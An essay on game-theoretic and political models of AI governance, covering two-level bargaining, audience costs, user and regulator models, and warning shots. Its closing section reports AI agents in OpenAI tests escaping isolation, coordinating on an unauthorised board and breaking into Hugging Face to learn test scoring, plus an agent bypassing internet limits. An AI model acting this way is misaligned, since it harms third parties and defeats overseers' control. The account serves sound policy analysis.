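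They claim that this can stabilise relations between the superpowers "without lengthy treaty negotiations", since states only have to recognise the position they are in. That would remove the need for ratification. But they also recommend formal understandings not to fortify data centres, and suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They hope that states will eventually build superintelligence together, slowly, and negotiate how to share the benefits. A legislature or court could obstruct any of these much more easily than a secret cyberattack.

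Domestic politics also affects whether the threat is credible. A government that bombs a data centre in a nuclear-armed country risks war, and its own citizens might think the risk absurd. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but a rival that sees public opposition to an attack may doubt that the other side would carry one out.

Citizens appear in the strategy mostly as people to protect, for instance by building data centres far from cities. The exception is a proposal to give each citizen a key to some computing power, which only that person could activate or lease out. If AI replaces most workers, people can no longer gain much by withholding labour, and the keys would give them something else to withhold. This would give citizens bargaining power, provided the government couldn't run the chips without them. However, the proposal is meant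 to deal with automation and is not part of the bargain between states.

### Negotiating at two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam set out the best-known framework for bargains that need consent at home. The paper begins with a 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to end government control of its domestic oil prices. All three had resisted these policies, but they carried out nearly everything they had promised.

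Putnam's explanation is that each government contained a minority that already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant while he let other countries push him into a stimulus he privately favoured. American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder over oil imports. Neither the foreign pressure nor the domestic minorities would have been enough alone. A model that gave each country a single set of aims would not have shown why the deal was possible.

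Putnam divides negotiations between states into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents accept or reject it, and they can't amend it without reopening the talks. A side's win-set is the set of Level I agreements that its constituents would accept. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but each was rejected in one capital or the other for domestic reasons.

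Ratification in this sense includes more than a vote on a treaty. If a government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the unions refuse to cooperate, Putnam counts that as a failure to ratify. By the same reasoning, a court that struck down an AI inspection scheme would be a ratifier. Ratifiers need not be democratic. The Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930, and a one-party state such as China may have powerful ratifiers whom foreigners can't easily identify.

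In most models of AI agreements, a state defects because it benefits from cheating. Putnam calls this voluntary defection and distinguishes it from involuntary defection, in which an agreement fails because a government that wants to keep its promise can't get its constituents to approve it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused.

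From abroad, deliberate defection can look the same as defection forced by opposition at home, so a government that wants to cheat may blame its parliament. Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, the punishment for both is a permanent return to racing. A more forgiving rule would suit a government that had honestly lost a vote, but would also encourage other governments to lose votes on purpose.

A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but it can also improve the terms for the side that has it. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators, the two thirds that the constitution requires. The warning was believable because the Panamanians could estimate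 the Senate vote themselves. Schelling also saw the danger that a negotiator may be bound to a position that the other side can't accept.

A limited search turned up no paper on AI that applies a two-level game to an agreement.

### Audience costs

Voters can sometimes bind a leader even when they have no say over a treaty. James Fearon, another political scientist, argued in 1994 that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers political losses at home, which he called audience costs. The risk of these losses makes threats more believable abroad, because a leader who was only bluffing would hesitate to take it. Fearon suggested that democracies might be better at signalling their intentions because their leaders may have more to lose.

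If he is right, it matters a good deal for MAIM whether a state makes its threats in public or in private. A president who announces on television that she will disable any rival project above a certain size puts her reputation at risk. She risks much less if intelligence agencies pass the warning privately, because the voters who might punish her never hear of it.

Later scholars doubted that audience costs matter much in practice. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit themselves, and that voters care more about the policy than about whether it matches an earlier threat. In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided them. Researchers can't settle the matter from the historical record, because leaders who expect to be punished heavily for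 backing down will try to avoid it, and the punishment then never happens. Still, a leader's promise about limits on AI training seems unlikely to bind her unless many voters remember it and care.

### A limit that two leaders and a ratifier can accept

Suppose that two leaders are negotiating a joint limit on AI development. Its strictness runs from 0 (no limit) to 1 (a complete halt). Leader A would like a loose limit and accepts anything from 0 to 0.4. Leader B would like a strict one and accepts anything from 0.2 to 0.7. They can therefore agree on anything from 0.2 to 0.4, and if they meet halfway they will settle on 0.3. In Putnam's simplest case the negotiators have no preferences of their own, but here a deal needs the consent of both leaders and of a ratifier in one of the countries. (All the numbers are invented.)

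| What the ratifier accepts | Deals still possible | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 and above | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 and below | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 0.1 and below | None | No deal |
| 0.45 and above | None | No deal |

A ratifier who accepts only 0.3 and above halves the range of possible deals and makes the likely deal stricter. The possible deals are the same whichever country the ratifier is in, but the country affects which leader benefits. If the ratifier is B's parliament, B gains in the way Schelling described, because she already wanted a strict limit and can truthfully say that her parliament won't accept less than 0.3. If it is A's parliament, A ends up with a stricter limit than he wanted and has a reason to look for a way round the vote.

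B might try to get the same result without a parliament by promising voters that she will never sign anything below 0.3. This works only if A believes that breaking the promise would hurt her more than losing the deal. If he expects her voters to forget the promise, he can wait.

A ratifier who rejects everything above 0.1 prevents a deal, since B won't go below 0.2. A ratifier who insists on at least 0.45 also prevents one, since A won't go above 0.4. If failing to reach a deal means having no limit, the most safety-minded ratifier in the table produces the same result as the one most hostile to limits.

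A safety-minded ratifier therefore has to base its demands on what A will accept, which makes it a player in the game rather than just a constraint on its leader, as a ratifier with a fixed win-set would be. It may not know what A will accept. Suppose it knows only that A's maximum is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. If it demands at least 0.3, there will be a deal, with an average strictness of 0.35. If it demands at least 0.4, there will be a deal only half the time, and the average strictness, counting failure as 0, will be about 0.21.

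### When consent helps

A veto can only remove possible deals. To make a deal more likely, a public has to change what the leaders will accept. If voters would reward A for signing, his maximum might rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The possible deals would then run from 0.2 to 0.6. The halfway point, 0.4, is stricter than the one the safety-minded ratifier achieved, and the wider range gives the leaders more room to agree. Something similar happened at Bonn, where people inside each government wanted what the other governments were asking for.

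A public toughens the terms of a deal when its minimum demand is acceptable to both leaders and the other side believes the public won't accept less. A visible count of senators who would reject a weaker deal is more convincing than a poll, because a poll doesn't bind anybody. The other side can protect itself by insisting that the negotiator get some freedom to compromise from people at home before talks begin.

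A public blocks a deal when it demands something outside the range that the leaders could agree on. If both leaders knew exactly what the ratifier would accept, they would either sign a treaty it would accept or sign none. Failed ratifications therefore come from misjudgements, and leaders seem especially likely to misjudge a public whose views on AI are still changing.

For the same reason, a ratified deal may not last. The ratifier that accepted a limit of 0.35 may lose the next election to one that rejects anything above 0.1. If the chance of that is 50%, the limit's expected strictness after the election is 0.175. A looser limit of 0.3 with broad support and a 90% chance of surviving has an expected strictness of 0.27.

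## Models that make users and the media players

A few papers give users, and sometimes journalists, choices of their own. The Anh Han co-authored the five that this section covers most fully, and many of the other co-authors worked on more than one. The Future of Life Institute funded the workshop that produced three of these papers. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

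These papers use models from evolutionary game theory. As in *To regulate or not*, successful strategies spread because others copy them. Here, users and developers are separate populations, so individuals copy only members of their own population, and a strategy's payoff depends on what the other populations do.

No agent in these models looks ahead, so under a strict definition none of them, including the developers, is a full player. But the users do have options and payoffs, which they lack in most race models.

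### Users, developers and regulators

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator. The user adopts an AI system or declines it. The developer builds it safely or unsafely, and the regulator enforces the rules or shirks. The paper's main examples use these payoffs:

- A user gains 4 from a safe system and 0 from declining. An unsafe system may still be slightly useful (a gain of 0.8, say) or harmful.
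- A developer earns 4 from a sale. Safety costs 0.5, and the fine for unsafe work is 1.5.
- A regulator receives 4 whenever the user adopts. Enforcement costs 0.5 in the cheap case and 5 in the expensive one, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5.

In the basic version, a regulator that shirks receives the same income as one that does its job, so all regulators end up shirking, regardless of the size of the fine. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety. Users adopt the unsafe systems if they are still slightly useful and decline them if they are harmful.

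One remedy is for the government to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but regulators can earn the reward only while some developers are unsafe. If all users adopt, enforcement costs 0.5 and each catch brings a net 1.5, enforcement is worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. As developers become safer, regulators stop enforcing, unsafe work returns, and regulators start enforcing again. If unsafe AI is harmful, this cycle doesn't begin in the simulations with finite populations, because users never start to adopt.

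The other remedy is for users to adopt only when the regulator has a good record, so that a regulator that shirks loses its income. Once all developers are safe and all users behave this way, the regulator gains by enforcing if the cost is less than the income of 4 it gets from adoption. At a cost of 0.5, the result is safe AI, working regulation and wide adoption, even if unsafe AI would be harmful. At a cost of 5, the remedy fails and can even leave users worse off, because they turn down unsafe systems that would have been slightly useful.

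This result depends heavily on who pays the regulator. The assumption that its income is tied to adoption might fit a private auditor, or an agency funded by a tax on AI sales. An agency that gets its budget from a legislature could lose users' trust without losing any money. Users would then have to complain to their legislators, who are not included in the model.

### Journalists who pay to investigate

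Users who care about a regulator's record need some way to learn it. *Media and responsible AI governance* adds a population of commentators. A commentator can pay to investigate and always find the truth, or save the money and guess. Correct reports improve a commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it. Investigating pays when

*y* × *p* × (*b* + *w*) > *c*,

where *y* is the share of users who follow the media, *p* the chance that a guess is wrong, *b* the reward for being right, *w* the loss from being wrong, and *c* the cost of investigating. Suppose that everyone follows the media, half of all guesses are wrong, and an error costs 1. An investigation that costs 0.5 then pays if there is any reward at all for being right. One that costs 5 pays only if the reward is above 9.

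The outcome depends on whether commentators investigate developers or regulators. If they investigate developers, users decline unsafe products, and an unsafe developer loses the whole sale. Safety is then profitable as long as it costs less than a sale is worth, even without a fine, and regulators in the model stop enforcing. If commentators investigate regulators instead, safe AI still requires a fine larger than the cost of safety and a regulator whose income exceeds the cost of enforcement. Investigating developers looks easier only because the model assumes that an investigator always discovers what a developer is doing, which is a strong assumption for a reporter outside an AI lab.

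*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removes the regulator from the model. Users can follow a free outlet that is no better than a coin toss, or pay for one that is right with probability *q*. If all users pay, the payoffs imply that safety is worthwhile for a developer when (2*q* − 1) times the value of a sale exceeds the cost of safety. If a sale is worth 4, the outlet has to be right more than about 56% of the time when safety costs 0.5, and more than 75% of the time when it costs 2. In the simulations, safe development and adoption collapse when reports are too unreliable, or when good reporting or safety is too expensive.

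Once nearly all developers are safe, users also have a reason to stop paying for reports, because each user does better by adopting everything and saving the money. Readers who pay for good journalism protect those who don't, but if enough users stop paying and adopt everything, unsafe work becomes profitable again.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give three real cases of media pressure. In 2024, Google improved its AI search answers after one that suggested putting glue in pizza sauce went viral. Apple changed how it reviewed Siri recordings after the *Guardian* reported in 2019 that contractors were listening to private ones. After a Vox investigation, OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it.

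These three cases are good evidence that reporting can change what companies do, but weaker evidence for the model, in which the press affects developers only by steering users away. The paper doesn't attribute the outcome of any of the cases to customers leaving, and the OpenAI clauses concerned employees, who aren't in the model.

### Language models in the roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game of users, developers and regulators. In each game, the same model played all three roles.

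In single-round games, letting users' trust depend on the regulator's record had opposite effects on GPT-4o and Mistral Large. GPT-4o's agents became more trusting and compliant, even when enforcement was expensive and the evolutionary model predicts failure. With Mistral Large, users declined to trust, developers acted unsafely and regulators shirked, even when enforcement was cheap and the evolutionary model predicts success.

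The two language models also behaved differently in ten-round games, where agents could react to earlier rounds. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's agents dipped and then recovered. Giving the agents personalities, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator, made the two models behave more alike. In both, users mostly didn't adopt, developers mostly built unsafely and regulators mostly didn't enforce the rules, although Buscemi and colleagues ran this test only under conditions where the evolutionary model predicts success.

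They hypothesize that the agents combine the payoffs with attitudes picked up from their training data. They also compare choosing a language model to choosing a sample of people for an experiment. If changing the language model reverses the main result, the experiment provides very little evidence of how real users would respond to a regulator's record.

### Trust as checking less

The earlier models equate trust with adoption. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its main examples, a user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. The user can always adopt, never adopt, or check every round and stop adopting if the developer was unsafe. Under two other strategies, the user checks every round until the developer has been safe, or unsafe, three times in a row, and then checks only a quarter of the time.

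A user who checks on a developer gives it a strong incentive to be safe. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round, from a sale worth 4 minus a safety cost of 0.5. An unsafe developer makes one sale and then loses the customer, so it averages at most 0.4 per round. Safety is therefore more profitable even with no fine. If the user always adopts, safety is more profitable only when the fine exceeds 0.5.

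However, a state in which every user checks and every developer is safe is never stable, because a user who stops checking saves the cost. Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can last:

- Nobody adopts and developers are unsafe. This is stable if unsafe AI is harmful to its users.
- Everyone adopts unsafe AI. This is stable if unsafe AI is still useful and the fine is below the cost of safety.
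- Everyone adopts safe AI. This is stable if the fine is above the cost of safety.

They also simulated a fine of 0.1, which was too low to work alone. Developers still became safe when checking was cheap. When checking cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, a quarter of what a safe system is worth to a user, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and adoption collapsed. Agents that learned by trial and error instead of by copying mostly stayed safe at a cost of 1, but not at 2. Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should make checking cheaper, for instance with accessible audits and standard documentation, and make penalties large enough to have an effect. Their model has no government to do either, since the fine is a parameter.

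### Users and citizens

Nearly all the choices these models give users are forms of exit, and no one in any of the models votes, strikes, sues or blocks a building. Users adopt or decline, sometimes after reading a report or checking the product. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) gives users the same two options when they come across AI-generated information.

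*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) goes slightly further by giving an option to people who never chose the software, such as job applicants. People subject to an institution's algorithm can fake the information it uses, and the institution responds by becoming stricter. But each person fakes alone, and doing so doesn't press the institution to change its rules.

The models also can't show whether users leaving a developer would slow a race. Each user meets one developer at a time and has no rival product to switch to, so a user who leaves one developer never strengthens another. *Trust AI Regulation?* lists the choice between AI systems as a topic for later research.

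A less obvious limit is that unsafe AI can harm only the people who use it, because all the payoff tables described above give 0 to a person who declines, even when the developer's system is unsafe. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad recipes, but wrong for a system that rejects job applicants and badly wrong for one that might cause a catastrophe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people can each gain 0.8 by adopting an unsafe product, and that each adoption harms every one of them by 0.002. If everyone adopts, each person gains 0.8 and loses 2, for a net of −1.2. They would all prefer that nobody adopted, but someone who declines on her own gives up 0.8 to spare herself 0.002, so everyone adopts. Better information won't help, because they may already know all of this, so they need a rule that binds everyone.

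In a formal model, a user decides only for herself, so her choice loses the developer at most one customer. A citizen, who may never have used the product, tries to change a rule for everybody, including people who disagree with her. A modeller can represent a user with just options and payoffs, but representing a citizen also requires a legislature, court or union that turns many people's wishes into one decision.

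### What a model with voice would need

The first thing to add is the cost of organising. Suppose that a safety law would be worth 10 to each of 1,000 people, that it passes if at least 100 of them join a campaign, and that joining costs each member 1. A campaign of 100 people would produce benefits of 10,000 at a cost of 100. But if people expect nobody else to join, nobody will, because one person can't get the law passed alone. If exactly 100 join, none of them wants to leave, because the campaign would fail. The other 900 get the law for free. Both outcomes are equilibria, even though people want the law equally in both.

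Someone should join the campaign only if she thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that it needs her. In a large campaign, the chance will usually be far lower. This is the free-rider problem. Paying for journalism and checking a developer's work raise a similar problem, except that people who check a product at least learn something useful to themselves.

People may also decide what to do by watching one another instead of calculating. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins a protest once enough others have. Suppose that, of 100 people, one needs no others to go first, the next needs one, the next two, and so on up to 99. One person starts and everyone follows. If the person who needed one other now needs two, the first person protests alone. A poll would barely distinguish the two groups, so a modeller can't predict the size of a protest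 from average opinion. This copying would be easy to add to an evolutionary model.

The second addition is a lab that spends money to shape opinion, as AI companies already do in politics. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, a commentator's reputation depends only on being right, and a developer can't buy advertising or refuse interviews. Suppose the safety law would cost a lab 2,000. The public's combined stake is five times as large, but each person would spend at most 10, while the lab could spend up to 2,000 without persuading anyone else to contribute. If the lab convinced people that the law was worth less than 1 to them, they wouldn't join even if they knew that joining would decide the outcome.

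Free-riding is a smaller problem for groups that need few members or have already organised. An author can sue alone if her expected damages exceed her legal costs. A town council can pay to fight a data centre's planning application with taxes that residents owe whether or not they care about the issue. Treating a litigant or a council as a player is therefore easier to justify than treating "the public" as one.

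## Warning shots and backlash: the public as a reaction

Strategy essays and scenarios give the public a larger role than formal models do. People in them march, answer polls, panic and sometimes vote, but nearly always in response to something a lab or government has already done. They seldom act on what they expect others to do next, so most of these publics are reaction functions. Some writers fear the reaction, and others hope it will slow the race.

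### Protests and approval ratings

The best-known scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American lab that automates its own research and ends up with an AI whose goals its makers didn't intend.

In *AI 2027*, 10,000 people attend an anti-AI protest in Washington in late 2026, when many fear for their jobs. The protest has no effect, and in the next paragraph the Defense Department quietly hires OpenBrain. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. The White House knows that AI is unpopular, so it offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and goes back to racing China. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts can't stop the company because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed.

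In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a whistleblower leaks a memo in October 2027 warning that the newest AI may be working against the company. The leak causes a "huge outcry", and the government steps up its oversight. But company leaders and senior defence officials then choose between slowing down and racing on, and the AI Futures Project notes that they would lose a lot of power by slowing down. The scenario has an ending for each choice, and the public doesn't make the decision in either ending.

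Unlike the public, OpenBrain looks ahead in the scenario, and it plans around public anger. It uses the danger of its models as a reason to tell the public less, and a security drive in May 2027 removes employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will leak. The AI Futures Project isn't recommending this, and one of its stated lessons is that an uninformed public will leave a small group to make pivotal decisions with little oversight.

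A scenario is evidence of what its writers find plausible, and *AI 2027* describes everything after 2026 as much less certain. The critic Gary Marcus, who considers it a work of fiction, reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that one of its creators has since pushed the dates back. A delay would also change the public's part, because if the events of 2027 happened in 2030, Americans would already have voted in the 2028 presidential election.

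Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, gives the public an even smaller role in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the United States government to take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, after a series of startling advances. He compares this to early 2020, when governments went from ignoring Covid to taking drastic measures within weeks. In his scenario, ordinary people get scared at about the same time as government officials, but the officials carry out the response.

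Nick Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, sorts possible futures into four plans. Plan A is an international agreement to slow down. In Plan B, the American government builds a lead over China and spends it on safety research. Companies lead in Plans C and D, with some concern for safety in C and very little in D. The post treats political will as a matter of how well policymakers understand AI, so it recommends expert advisers and a congressional committee. Marsh expects AI companies to lobby against any deal that unplugs their chips, so he proposes equipment that would let data centres run existing models but not train new ones. He does not plan for a similar reaction from voters. The plan in Axios' *First look* (2026), a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, also depends on a deal between governments.

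### Backlash as a force to prepare for

Three other writers take public anger more seriously.

Anton Leicht's *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* (2025) argues that support for building advanced AI could collapse quickly. The cause might be a change of party in Washington, the loss of white-collar jobs, or an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, which undermined support for nuclear power. His example of resistance is the American longshoremen's union, which blocked the automation of ports even though rival countries had automated theirs. He expects AI to threaten people who are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers.

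Unlike a public that merely gets frightened, the longshoremen belong to a union that could foresee automation, bargain over it and stop work. Leicht mostly asks what policy specialists should do before such groups' opposition hardens, and his answer includes compensating the losers and giving their interests "a real political outlet". He prefers this to having safety campaigners build a mass movement.

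Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026), predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He cites a poll in which 26% of voters felt positive about AI and 46% negative. As job losses and misuse affect people personally, he argues, pressure will build until the government has to act, and the longer it waits, the more likely it is to pass a hasty law that neither protects people nor preserves America's lead. He wants the government to test models before release, share the economic gains and tighten controls on technology for China. In effect, he treats voters as a source of pressure and gives experts until 2028 to decide which policies it leads to.

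The historian Niall Ferguson comes closest to treating the public as a physical quantity. His Hoover Institution working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), lists nine constraints on the AI race, including training data, chip factories, lithography machines, electricity and the capacity of capital markets. The ninth is "the growing public backlash". Regulation isn't on the list because he thinks the United States has consciously decided against it.

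A backlash, unlike a shortage of electricity, may respond to an advertising campaign. Ferguson's paper describes people trying to weaken the backlash or get around it. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $125 million to argue that AI rules would stifle innovation and help China. Another group ran advertisements urging Congress to ban state AI laws, but the campaign failed, partly because Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon opposed the ban.

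| Text | What the public does | When | Who plans around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Protests, disapproves, erupts over a leak | From late 2026 | OpenBrain and the White House |
| Aschenbrenner | Takes fright | Around 2026 or 2027 | Nobody |
| Marsh | Nothing | Never | Nobody |
| Leicht | Resists automation, may back anti-AI politicians | After accidents or job losses | Policy specialists, if they take his advice |
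| McGuire | Votes on AI | 2028 | The federal government, if it takes his advice |
| Ferguson | Opposes data centres, wants regulation | Already | Industry-funded political groups |

### The warning-shot argument

Hopes for a useful public reaction often rest on a warning shot, a visible AI accident or misuse, short of catastrophe, that is expected to change opinion or policy. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

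1. An accident happens that is serious but not fatal to civilisation.
2. People outside the lab notice it.
3. They blame it on AI, and not on a careless employee or a badly configured computer.
4. Opinion shifts.
5. Policy follows.
6. The policy is apt, meaning that it reduces the danger that the accident revealed.

If each step has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing the whole sequence is 53%. At 70% per step, it falls to about 12%. If five accidents each had an independent 12% chance of completing the sequence, the chance that at least one would do so is 47%. But the outcomes probably aren't independent, because a legislature that couldn't agree on a law after the first accident may be just as divided after the fifth.

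Nate Soares of MIRI disputes the fifth and sixth premises in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022). In early 2021, he had told fellow effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. Covid had killed millions and cost trillions, and he thought a sensible first response would be to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few people had a financial interest in that research, whereas enormous sums depend on AI. He argued that if governments couldn't coordinate on the easier problem, they wouldn't manage to coordinate on AI. By 2022, he wrote, he and his allies had tried hard to change pandemic policy and achieved "approximately nothing".

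Soares considers two replies. The first is that AI may need only modest help from governments, an argument he says he doesn't really understand. The second is that advisers who were junior in 2021 will be senior when the AI accident comes. He has some sympathy for the second argument but doubts that good advisers have much effect.

His readers offered better objections. Covid is one case among several, and governments did act on the Y2K computer bug, on loose Soviet nuclear weapons and after the attacks of September 2001. One reader noted that reforms usually take six to ten years of work and many failures, and credited the law letting Medicare negotiate drug prices partly to an eight-year campaign costing $100 million. Events since 2022 have also weakened his example. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function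 research in countries such as China, and a pause at home until new rules were ready. The order fell far short of a global ban, and while a five-year delay might be tolerable for virology, it would be too long for a technology that changes every few months.

In Soares's account, the public hardly matters, because the test is whether advisers can persuade officials. Katja Grace, by contrast, points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies already hold back potentially profitable technologies, including human cloning and some genetic engineering, often without waiting for a disaster. One of her suggestions for AI is to organise researchers who fear their own work to refuse collectively to do it. These people have options and act on what they expect to happen, so they come closer to being players than anyone in the other texts.

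The first premise may not be necessary either, since a reaction can begin before anyone is hurt. Ferguson remarks that Americans are turning against AI "before its effects have really been felt". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (2026) describes officials going from sneering at safety to something like "a mild panic" within a year, over a model that could find security holes in widely used software.

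### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half the core melted. The plant declared an emergency that morning, and around 140,000 people left the area in the following days.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident criticised the operators' training, the company and the regulator at least as much as the machinery. But the public already had a story that seemed to explain the accident, because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* similarly argues that earlier beliefs shape how people respond to warnings about AI. Its writer reacted at once to ChatGPT because of beliefs formed years before, while other warnings failed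 because even the experts disagreed about what was happening.

Support for new reactors fell, and the regulator then stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. As Ferguson notes, every American nuclear utility joined a new industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

Leicht is right that the growth of American nuclear power stalled after the Three Mile Island accident, but the accident added to a decline that had already begun. Orders for new reactors had dropped from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, mainly because costs had risen and demand for electricity had slowed. AI companies in 2026 have rising revenue and investors eager to give them more money, so a shock of the same size might slow them less.

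The residents did not get control over the plant either. In a non-binding vote in 1982, people in the surrounding counties opposed restarting its undamaged reactor by about two to one, but it restarted in 1985.

Whether the policy was a good response depends on which effects one counts. American reactors became more reliable in the following decades, which suggests that the new standards worked. The accident itself had no detectable effect on health, but to the extent that it kept utilities burning coal, it probably caused deaths through air pollution.

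### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

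According to OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage of it, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A victim with weaker security might have taken longer to notice or never found out. Whether the second premise held therefore depended on whom the agents happened to attack.

The third premise looks strong, since OpenAI and METR both traced the attack to AI agents. But people can agree that AI agents carried out an attack and still disagree about why it happened. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. People who blame the configuration will want better test environments, while others may blame the models and want to stop training them.

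Public opinion had little room to shift. Before the break-in, Ferguson was already citing a poll in which two thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's rapid development and 76% thought it needed regulation. These majorities had not led to a binding federal law. On 2 June, the president signed a weakened order asking companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. If a lack of public concern isn't what is holding back regulation, a warning shot that increases concern won't help much.

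The companies acted before the government did. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, seven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got round a restriction on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

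None of these pauses required premises 4 to 6. One of Soares's readers had suggested in 2022 that a warning shot might lead labs to slow down without any change in policy. A voluntary pause is also the weakest kind of result, because the company can end the pause whenever it wants.

Official action came later, and only part of it appears to have been a response to the accident. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, and this was plainly a response to the break-in. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating the industry. But Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, so the incident can't have started it.

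The most prominent response was a White House accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing, and the promises are not legally enforceable.

Ferguson quotes the political economist Andy Hall's four tests for effective regulation in the American tradition: independent expert assessment, a consequence for staying out, broad participation, and an external backstop with real authority. The accord does reasonably well on participation and might do well on assessment, depending on what the auditors get to see. It fails the other two. The nuclear industry's institute was also a private body, but it was backed by a regulator that could shut down a reactor. As of early October 2026, the sixth premise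 therefore looks doubtful. Voters get their first national chance to respond in November's midterm elections.

### Lucas's objection

A strategist might use Three Mile Island, Covid and Hugging Face to estimate how often accidents lead to strict laws, then put that figure in a model. *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), by the economist Robert Lucas, explains what can go wrong with this.

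Lucas was writing about statistical models that governments used to choose economic policy. Suppose past data show that unemployment falls when inflation rises, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand and hire more workers. A government that relies on this pattern might create inflation on purpose. But the pattern depends on firms being surprised. Once they came to expect it, they would stop hiring in response, and the country would be left with the inflation. People plan around the policy they expect, so their responses change when the policy changes.

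Labs and campaigners can likewise change the public's response to an accident. In a small model with invented numbers, a lab and a campaign group each spend money after an accident to influence whether a strict law passes. The law's chance of passing equals the campaigners' share of the total spending. The law is worth 25 to the campaigners and would cost the lab 100. In equilibrium, the campaigners spend 4 and the lab spends 16, so the law has a 20% chance of passing.

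Now suppose the lab gets close to a very profitable product, so the law would cost it 225. The lab spends 20.25, the campaigners get discouraged and spend 2.25, and the chance of a law falls to 10%. The accident and the public's opinions are the same as before. A forecaster relying on earlier accidents would still predict 20%, and would be most wrong near the end of the race, when the forecast matters most.

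Both sides are already trying to shape the reaction. The industry is spending money on politics, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a New York legislator on the "long history" of technology companies saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. This makes OpenAI's call in September for mandatory national rules hard to interpret. OpenAI might want the rules, credit for asking for them, or a say in drafting them.

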